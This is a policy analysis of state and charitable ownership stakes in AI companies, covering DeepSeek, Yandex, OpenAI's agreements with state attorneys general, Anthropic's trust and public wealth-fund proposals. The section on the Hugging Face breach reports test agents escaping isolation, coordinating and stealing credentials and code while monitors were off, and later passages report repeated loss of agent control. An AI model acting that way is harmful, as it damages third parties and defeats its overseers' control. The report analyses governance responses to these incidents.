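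Other studies find advantages to state investment. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared state and private venture funds. The state funds backed companies with weaker early records, yet those companies grew faster, and private funds often followed the state's lead. Of the AI companies with both kinds of investor, 71% took government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Officials may have chosen companies they planned to help in other ways, so the investment itself may not have caused the faster growth. *State Ownership and Firm Innovation in China* (2016), which followed Chinese manufacturers over time, found that state ownership brought them research money but made them less efficient at turning it into inventions, and that a minority state stake gave the best balance.

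*When does ownership matter?*, the study closest to the question of special rights, examined changes to Chinese corporate charters that gave existing owners more control without changing how much they owned. Profits, productivity and innovation all rose afterwards, most of all where the changes were substantial. So extra rights alone can change a company. However, the owners in that study were established state shareholders with an interest in better management, which a 1% holder whose job is to approve the head censor does not have.

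### DeepSeek's one voting investor

The clearest case of a special state holding in a Chinese AI developer dates from June 2026, when DeepSeek, which its founder Liang Wenfeng controls, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from outside investors for the first time. TrendForce (2026) reports that investors had to buy in through a partnership managed by Liang, not directly, and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government vehicle, which invested 1 billion yuan directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time.

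The fund supplied about 2% of the money. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports a stock exchange filing that implies DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan, so at that price the fund owns about 0.3% of the company. It cannot outvote Liang. Chinese company law lets direct shareholders read financial reports and the minutes of shareholders' meetings, which gives the fund more information than the partnership's investors have. The fund's freedom to sell may also give it some influence, since a sudden exit by the state would alarm the investors who could not sell.

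The state fund is not publicly known to have a board seat or a veto over models. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang told potential investors DeepSeek would put research before quick profits and keep its models open, so he seems to have given up little control. The state had also influenced DeepSeek's work before it owned a stake. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed its next model. If that report is right, encouragement from officials set DeepSeek back more than the fund's vote is known to have.

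Powerful state-backed institutions also took part in a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had already raised about 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 from funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Those were ordinary investments by local governments, the state investors that fund managers minded least.

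### Yandex's golden share

Yandex created its golden share in 2009, two years before it listed in New York, and sold it for €1 to Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Sberbank could veto the purchase of more than 25% of the company. According to ITMO News, Arkady Volozh, Yandex's chief executive, later said the share guaranteed that no major international company or Russian business group would buy Yandex.

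By 2019 the Kremlin wanted more control. A bill in parliament would have capped foreign ownership of large internet companies at 20%, later raised to 49%, and investors feared a state takeover, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*. That November, Yandex negotiated a compromise in which Sberbank gave up its golden share for €1 and the share passed to a new Public Interest Foundation with a board of eleven Russian citizens. The bill's sponsor then withdrew it.

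The foundation could block anyone from accumulating more than 10% of the votes. It nominated two of Yandex's twelve directors. Under the terms published by GuruFocus, these two sat on a committee that oversaw sales of important intellectual property, transfers of Russian users' personal data to foreigners and changes to the company's data protection rules. According to Hult, the foundation could also temporarily replace the management.

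This is better evidence for the protection reading than anything in China, because Yandex could point to a specific law it had avoided. The protection was partial. The political analyst Stanovaya (2019) thought the compromise left the company open to further pressure. The state also did not need the share to influence the news. A law in force since 2017 made news aggregators liable for stories from unregistered outlets, so Yandex's widely read news page dropped those outlets.

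After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares and the European Union put sanctions on Volozh, who resigned. In February 2024 the Dutch parent company agreed to sell the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. Russian rules required the parent, as a foreign seller, to accept a discount of at least 50%. Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex* reported that the foundation intended to vote for the sale and would keep its role in the Russian business after it.

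The foundation is not publicly known to have refused anything. By 2024 its veto hardly mattered, because the sale needed the government's approval and the government had set the discount. Yandex had chosen a foundation to put some distance between the golden share and the Kremlin, which may have reassured investors in 2019, but the foundation's independence did not protect them once the state could impose its terms directly.

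## OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's structure resembles the one Yandex adopted in 2019, because in both cases a foundation holds a special class of shares in the company. But OpenAI's foundation is an American charity, and state attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court. California and Delaware used that power in October 2025 to obtain written promises about who appoints OpenAI's directors and who can stop it from releasing a model.

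### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most work as well as people can. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit kept control.

California and Delaware could oversee OpenAI without a law about AI because their attorneys general already had authority over charities. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so the states give their attorneys general the power to do so. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to help. For OpenAI, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those people are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable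 assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that being a nonprofit had made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. SoftBank could also cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was conducting his own review.

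In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. Its original proposal, which was public, would reportedly have given the nonprofit a stake worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation. The nonprofit ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

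The attorneys general were not solely responsible for OpenAI's concessions. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop the conversion, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made the $30 billion figure hard to defend. Even so, OpenAI accepted much less than it had publicly asked for, so the negotiation meets the test of constraint. The coalition thinks the public still lost, because the old structure capped investors' profits and reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and the new one does neither.

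### What OpenAI promised

Most of the terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained nearly the same terms in a separate statement of no objection.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. These rights amount to a golden share held by a charity instead of a government minister. They last only as long as the foundation keeps the shares, and the foundation's own board decides whether to give up the shares.

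Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of the nine directors serving in September 2026. If the foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, assuming one vote per share. Removal over the foundation's opposition is unlikely for now but will become more likely if new share issues shrink its stake.

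On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This goes further than Delaware's general law on public benefit corporations, but the mission does not require caution. A director could vote for a risky release in good conscience if they believed humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI before a less careful rival. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a safety and security issue.

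The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board. It oversees the safety of the company's model development and releases, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors.

The attorney general's own rights are mostly rights to information. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission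 at least once a year.

When a transaction requires notice, Bonta has three weeks to go to court, whereas a British minister can stop the sale of Rolls-Royce's submarine reactor business by withholding consent. Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review those transactions. California has to pay for any specialists he wants to test a model or examine one of the committee's decisions.

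### A contract without a supervising judge

The memorandum is a contract, and disputes over it go to a state court in San Francisco. It differs from a consent decree in almost every way that affects enforcement.

| | OpenAI's memorandum, 2025 | AT&T's consent decree, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the terms | The attorney general and OpenAI | A judge, after public comment |
| What the state can see | Notices, meetings and public reports | Company records, staff interviews, reports under oath |
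| Who decides on a breach | A judge, if one side sues | The judge already in charge of the case |
| Penalty | None stated | Fines or prison for contempt |
| How long it lasts | Until both sides agree to end it | Until the court or Congress ends it |

If OpenAI refused to publish its annual report, Bonta would have to sue, prove that OpenAI had broken the agreement, and win an order to publish. The judge could punish OpenAI for contempt only if it then disobeyed that order, whereas under a consent decree the government would already have the order.

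Because no judge oversees the memorandum, it is also easier to loosen. A later attorney general could end it by signing a letter, and OpenAI's critics would have no hearing at which to object. The government weakened AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment in much the same way.

Bonta's stronger threat is to ask a court to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI misled him, since he agreed not to oppose it on the condition that the company had given him accurate information. But investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. A judge would hesitate to undo a transaction they had relied on, just as a president would hesitate to make Nippon Steel sell U.S. Steel.

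An attorney general's older power over charities may be more useful. The foundation's directors owe legal duties to the mission and to the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could therefore sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorney general would have to prove the committee's motive, which would be difficult without its records.

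### The committee's record

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the board expanded the committee's authority and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make AI models robust, became its chair.

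The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more data had held up other models and that the company had never resisted.

A developer that releases a model late loses sales and perhaps its lead, so these delays probably meet the test of constraint. The public does not know which models were late or for how long, so outsiders cannot estimate the loss. Managers might not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. The committee also had this power before October 2025, and the memorandum explicitly carried over its existing practice, so the two attorneys general may have preserved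 a restraint that OpenAI had already chosen.

The foundation's independence from the company is doubtful. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. If the foundation reviewed a decision by the company's board, the other nine would be reviewing their own work. In July, the foundation had added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

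The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so by a narrow definition OpenAI complies easily. By the coalition's count, however, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published for the memorandum's first anniversary, cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares.

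The committee's members are part-time directors with no visible staff. The foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

Under the memorandum, the company must lend the foundation any staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore have its own experts if the directors insisted. It may already get help from the company's safety teams, but the agreement that governs this support is not public. If so, the committee would depend on the people it is supposed to check, as Facebook's privacy assessor did.

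The foundation also gains when OpenAI grows quickly. By December 2026 it held $167 billion, most of it in its OpenAI stake, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The money would pay for medical research and other good causes, but if the directors used their power to halt a release, they would reduce their own charity's wealth.

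### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

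OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on the company's own reports and news coverage. In May a team noticed agents from separate tests communicating but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired the fault and resumed testing three days later. The software that usually checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

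OpenAI has not revealed whether the committee heard about any of these warnings before the attack. It said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have helped because the agents were running on models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees model development, which should cover testing, but it can act only on what it is told. Kolter receives the papers that go to the company's directors. If the people who let the test continue on 27 June did not tell the board, those papers would not have informed him.

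Engineers seem to have made the important decisions during an experiment, sometimes within days of one another, and a committee of part-time directors could hardly have made them instead. The committee could have set a rule in advance, for example that any test must stop when an agent gets out of its enclosure and can restart only with the committee's consent. No such rule is publicly known to have existed. An attorney general who meets the company's managers once a quarter would have been even further from these decisions.

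OpenAI did more than apologise. It called the breach a potential "warning shot", published a long technical report in August, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It paused much of the work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security rules, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause must have cost the company money, but outsiders cannot tell whether the committee, fear of lawsuits or the managers' own alarm prompted it.

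OpenAI's critics reply that it should have written those rules earlier. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached the most dangerous level of ability. By September it had classed Astra's hacking skills at that level without publishing the update.

### The terms due in October 2026

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director to sit only on the foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend, and he now advises the federal centre that tests frontier models. At the centre he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation said he would join the Safety and Security Committee and observe the company's board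 without a vote. It also credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance.

The *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is true of the numbers, but OpenAI made a bolder choice of person than the memorandum required. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI would have picked someone else if it had wanted a quiet director. The memorandum required it to appoint somebody by October, and the uproar over Hugging Face probably influenced whom it chose.

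The first annual report was also due around the anniversary, although the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date. OpenAI had not published one by September, and it is unclear whether it produced one by the end of October. The report matters a great deal because the documents that define the committee's authority, its right of approval over the company's actions and the support it receives are all secret. The memorandum requires only that the report show progress towards the mission, so a report with little detail would probably comply.

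Critics sometimes overstate their case. The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the restructuring removed safety from the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain, also a critic of OpenAI, finds no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rates OpenAI as compliant on that term. It also rates the committee's power to halt releases as compliant. Its strongest doubts are about whether directors really put the mission first on safety and whether the foundation has enough staff.

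### California goes to court

Other states had no agreement with OpenAI to rely on when they responded to the breach. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

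California had regular meetings with OpenAI and a promise of timely information, but it too eventually used subpoenas. Bonta says OpenAI answered them with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that he sued both the company and the foundation on 16 November. He accuses them of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully they did it.

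California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control, which it attributes to current and former employees. The wording matches Christiano's statement on joining the foundation's board, so Bonta is using a director's words against the foundation.

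The complaint's first page cites laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any company, and does not cite the memorandum. Bonta had good reason to choose these laws, because the one on business practices carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe up to $200,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had relied on a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Any penalty that fell on the foundation would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office protects.

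California also has a 2025 safety statute for frontier AI developers, Senate Bill 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI published a separate framework for Senate Bill 53 in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. It might therefore not cover the models behind the July attack.

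On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would work on its premises and assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes with the assessors and publishing their findings. The assessors could supply the technical skill that the memorandum does not provide for, much as Microsoft's technical committee did. But the government chose one of that committee's three experts and none of OpenAI's assessors, and the memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to keep the assessors.

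In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition has asked Bonta to value the foundation's assets independently and review its governance before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice of a listing only if it would change the company's mission or control, or the foundation's special rights. Critics also want OpenAI to promise not to use the foundation's shares for the 5% stake the company has offered the federal government.

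### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust before any government asked for one. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the federal government.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company and are more clearly separate from it than most OpenAI Foundation directors are from OpenAI, but they control less. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints every director of its company, while Anthropic's trust can directly fill only three of seven board seats, according to the company's 2026 prospectus. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no publicly known right to halt a release.

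No public officer has a known right to enforce Anthropic's trust. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, either the company or a group of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. Large enough majorities of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has never been a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware have no charitable assets to protect at the company, and only stockholders can enforce its public benefit purpose.

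Public officials have some indirect powers. Securities regulators can act if the prospectus misdescribes the trust, but they cannot make the trustees do their job. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve any Delaware company that abuses its powers, but that is far too drastic a remedy for a dispute over a board seat.

The incidents of 2026 do not show which structure works better. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's breach more serious, but the difference could be due more to the models and tests than to the boards. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies under consumer protection law, which applies to them equally.

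## Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

California's agreement with OpenAI does not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive each suggested that the public should own part of AI companies.

Some supporters of public stakes want Americans to share in AI companies' profits, especially if AI takes their jobs. Others want the government to be able to stop a company from doing something dangerous. These aims are easy to confuse because ordinary shares usually carry both a claim on profits and votes. But a government entitled to 5% of a company's profits, with no votes, could give the public money without having any say over which models the company released.

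### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "early and exploratory". One was a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, he wanted every leading American developer to give up 5% too. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman is not publicly known to have offered the government votes, a board seat or a veto.

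An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request six days before the report. But Altman first put the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, so he was not simply reacting to the delay.

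Google, Meta and Anthropic had not signalled that they would join. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier suggested national wealth funds that hold AI shares, but that in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about taxes and universal capital accounts as ways to support people who lose work. None of the five share classes in Anthropic's prospectus is reserved for the government.

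### Trump's partnership

On 5 June Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies, the Miami Herald reported. The remark surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

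Trump has not published any terms, so it is unclear whether he wants voting rights. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. But as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, no such fund exists and an executive order cannot create one.

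### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a tax, paid in shares, on any company with yearly receipts above $200 million from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 more, cutting an investor's 10% stake to 5%. If the company later issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to issue matching shares to the government.

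A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would choose the members from lists submitted by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt shareholders, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The directors the president appointed to Fannie Mae's board did not have this freedom. The bill does not rank the five goals for cases where they conflict.

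Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the government might get much more. Many small shareholders never vote, so half the votes would probably win every seat at an ordinary listed company. If holders of 80% of the other shares voted, all against the government, it would still win each contest with 50% of all votes to their 40%. At OpenAI, the government could instead deadlock with the OpenAI Foundation over every appointment, because its shares would have to match each existing class, giving it half of the Class N shares that appoint the directors.

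The bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since the commission would pursue the same goals in every boardroom. If a court did enforce it, the commission might be unable to make all the developers hold back a dangerous kind of model at once, which is what a cautious owner would most want to do.

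Companies that run other businesses, such as Google and Meta, would have 90 days to split off their AI work, while AT&T had two years to give up its local telephone companies. The drafting also looks hurried, because one clause bars commissioners from sitting on company boards and another requires a report on what they do on those boards.

BillTrack50 records that the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. According to Roll Call, it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman met Sanders in June and told him he could not support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea.

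### The academic plan behind it

According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Sanders's bill builds on a proposal that law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz published in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law* in 2025. Very large AI companies would pay a new tax in stock, and a public trust would hold the shares. Because the shares would match the classes that investors already own, the public would get ordinary votes but no special veto.

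Bearer-Friend and Polcz also make a good argument for taking shares rather than cash. A company can report large profits to its investors and almost none to the tax authorities, but it cannot shrink the government's shareholding without shrinking other shareholders' holdings too.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, thinks their plan is a good beginning but too weak. He values it mainly as a way to regulate the companies, so he would add a golden share.

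| | Size of stake | Votes | Board seats | Veto | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | None announced | None announced | None announced | No transfer publicly known |
| Trump's partnership | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No published terms |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Yes, in every class that has them | As many as the shares allow | No separate veto, but half the votes can block | In committee |
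| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A share of each class | Yes, in proportion | No reserved seats | No | Academic proposal |

### What 5% of OpenAI would yield

At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, the rate Sanders proposes for his own fund, it would distribute $2.1 billion a year, or about $6 a person.

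Even the $6 would be hard to raise, because OpenAI is losing money and pays no dividend. The fund could sell shares, but if it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, after ten years it would own about 3% of OpenAI instead of 5%. Avi-Yonah raises the same difficulty and adds that a fund that keeps selling may eventually run out of revenue.

If OpenAI made large profits and paid them all out, the government's 5% stake would bring in about as much as raising the federal corporate tax rate on those profits from 21% to 25%. Out of every $100 of profit, the current tax leaves $79 for shareholders, and the government's 5% of that would be $3.95.

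A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government almost no power over the company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, so the government could not fill any board seats, and its 5% of the vote would fall far short of the 67% needed to remove a director. Like any stockholder in a Delaware company, the government could ask to inspect some company records if it had a proper purpose, but it could not delay the release of a model.

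The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth about $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that value would come to about $117 a person.

Sanders's fund would be much larger. His office values it at $7 trillion and promises each American more than $1,000 a year (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The sum is right, since paying out 5% of $7 trillion each year would give $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. But Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and companies would have to pay the same amount to the owners of the other half of their shares. Dividends would then total $700 billion a year, more than all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. A smaller payout is possible, but $1,000 is not realistic while many AI companies lose money.

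### Intel: a large stake with tied votes

In August 2025 the US government converted grants for the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of its shares, at $20.47 each. The government received no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on shareholder matters, with limited exceptions. It therefore gave up most of the influence that a tenth of the votes would normally carry.

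The deal also loosened the conditions the government had placed on Intel. Under the original grants, Intel received money as it reached agreed milestones in building its factories. The new deal gave Intel the money sooner and dropped most of those milestones. It kept some restrictions, including a ban on using the funds for dividends or share buybacks.

The government also received a warrant that could still constrain the company. It gives the government the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. At a market price of $100, using the warrant would transfer about $19 billion from other shareholders to the government. Intel's directors would have to count that transfer as a cost of selling the factories, and it would grow with the share price.

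By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, Axios reported, and the government's stake, which cost $8.9 billion, was worth more than $40 billion. Other chipmakers' shares had also risen strongly, so the government's ownership cannot explain the whole gain. There is no publicly known case of the government using its shares to change what Intel did. Trump's influence was more visible two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares and he publicly demanded that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. He dropped the demand after they met.

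### Renault: a fifth of the shares against the board

The French state used its shares in the car maker Renault much more aggressively. A French law of 2014 doubled the votes of shares held for two years, unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting opposed the change. In April 2015, Renault's board asked its shareholders to keep one vote per share. The state stood to gain from double votes, and according to R Street, a free-market American think tank, the economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's holding from 15% to almost 20% for the vote.

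The board won about 60% of the votes, short of the two-thirds it needed. To block the board, the state needed only a third of the votes cast. If holders of 60% of all votes attend a meeting, a holder of 20% has a third of the votes present. The larger stake would not have been enough for the state to pass a proposal of its own.

R Street exaggerates when it calls this "direct, limitless political control". Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, objected to the French state's growing influence, and in December 2015 the state agreed to cap its votes at 17.9% on most decisions. In 2016 it helped a majority of shareholders reject the chief executive's pay in an advisory vote, but the board paid him anyway. In 2017 the state sold the shares it had bought to increase its influence.

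The Renault vote meets the test of constraint because the board lost something it had asked for. That dispute was about voting rights, while the state's next big intervention was about ownership. In 2019 Fiat Chrysler proposed a merger with Renault, the state's representatives on Renault's board asked for more time, and Fiat Chrysler withdrew, blaming French politics. The state then owned only 15% of Renault. Its influence depended less on the size of its stake than on the company's belief that the government could make a merger difficult in other ways.

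### A government that owns what it regulates

Critics on the left and the right object that a government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to go easy on it. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a sympathetic piece on Schneier on Security, warns that public ownership entangles the public interest with company profits. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that government buyers might favour companies in which the state has a stake.

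The government's conflict of interest grows with its stake. Suppose a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion. With a 5% stake, the government would lose about $4 billion, less than 0.1% of its annual spending. With a 50% stake, it would lose about $43 billion, and voters who had come to expect a yearly payment would notice.

General Motors is an inconclusive test of whether public ownership affects safety regulation. The Treasury took 61% of the car maker in its 2009 rescue and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which its own compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal road safety agency had looked at the problem in 2010, while the government was GM's main owner, and decided against a formal investigation. It had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any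 shares, so ownership was probably not the reason. Taxpayers also lost more than $10 billion on the GM stake, which Avi-Yonah cites as a case in which the government might sell at a gain.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress would create their fund openly and could write rules against conflicts of interest. The economist Dean Baker argues that the government already shares in companies' fortunes by collecting 21% of their profits in tax. He is right, but listed shares have a public daily price that a president can boast about, and future tax receipts do not.

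Other countries have better safeguards for their public funds. According to the Hoover Institution, a board independent of politicians runs Canada's national pension fund, and ministers cannot change the law governing the fund without broad agreement among the provinces. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators rarely supervise the companies in its portfolio. It may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares. The United States could adopt a board like Canada's but could not invest only abroad as Norway does, because the AI companies in question are American.

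Protections that keep politicians from directing a public fund suit one meant to share profits, but they would defeat the purpose of one meant to give the state control, because politicians could not use it to stop a dangerous release.

### Whether state ownership slows companies down

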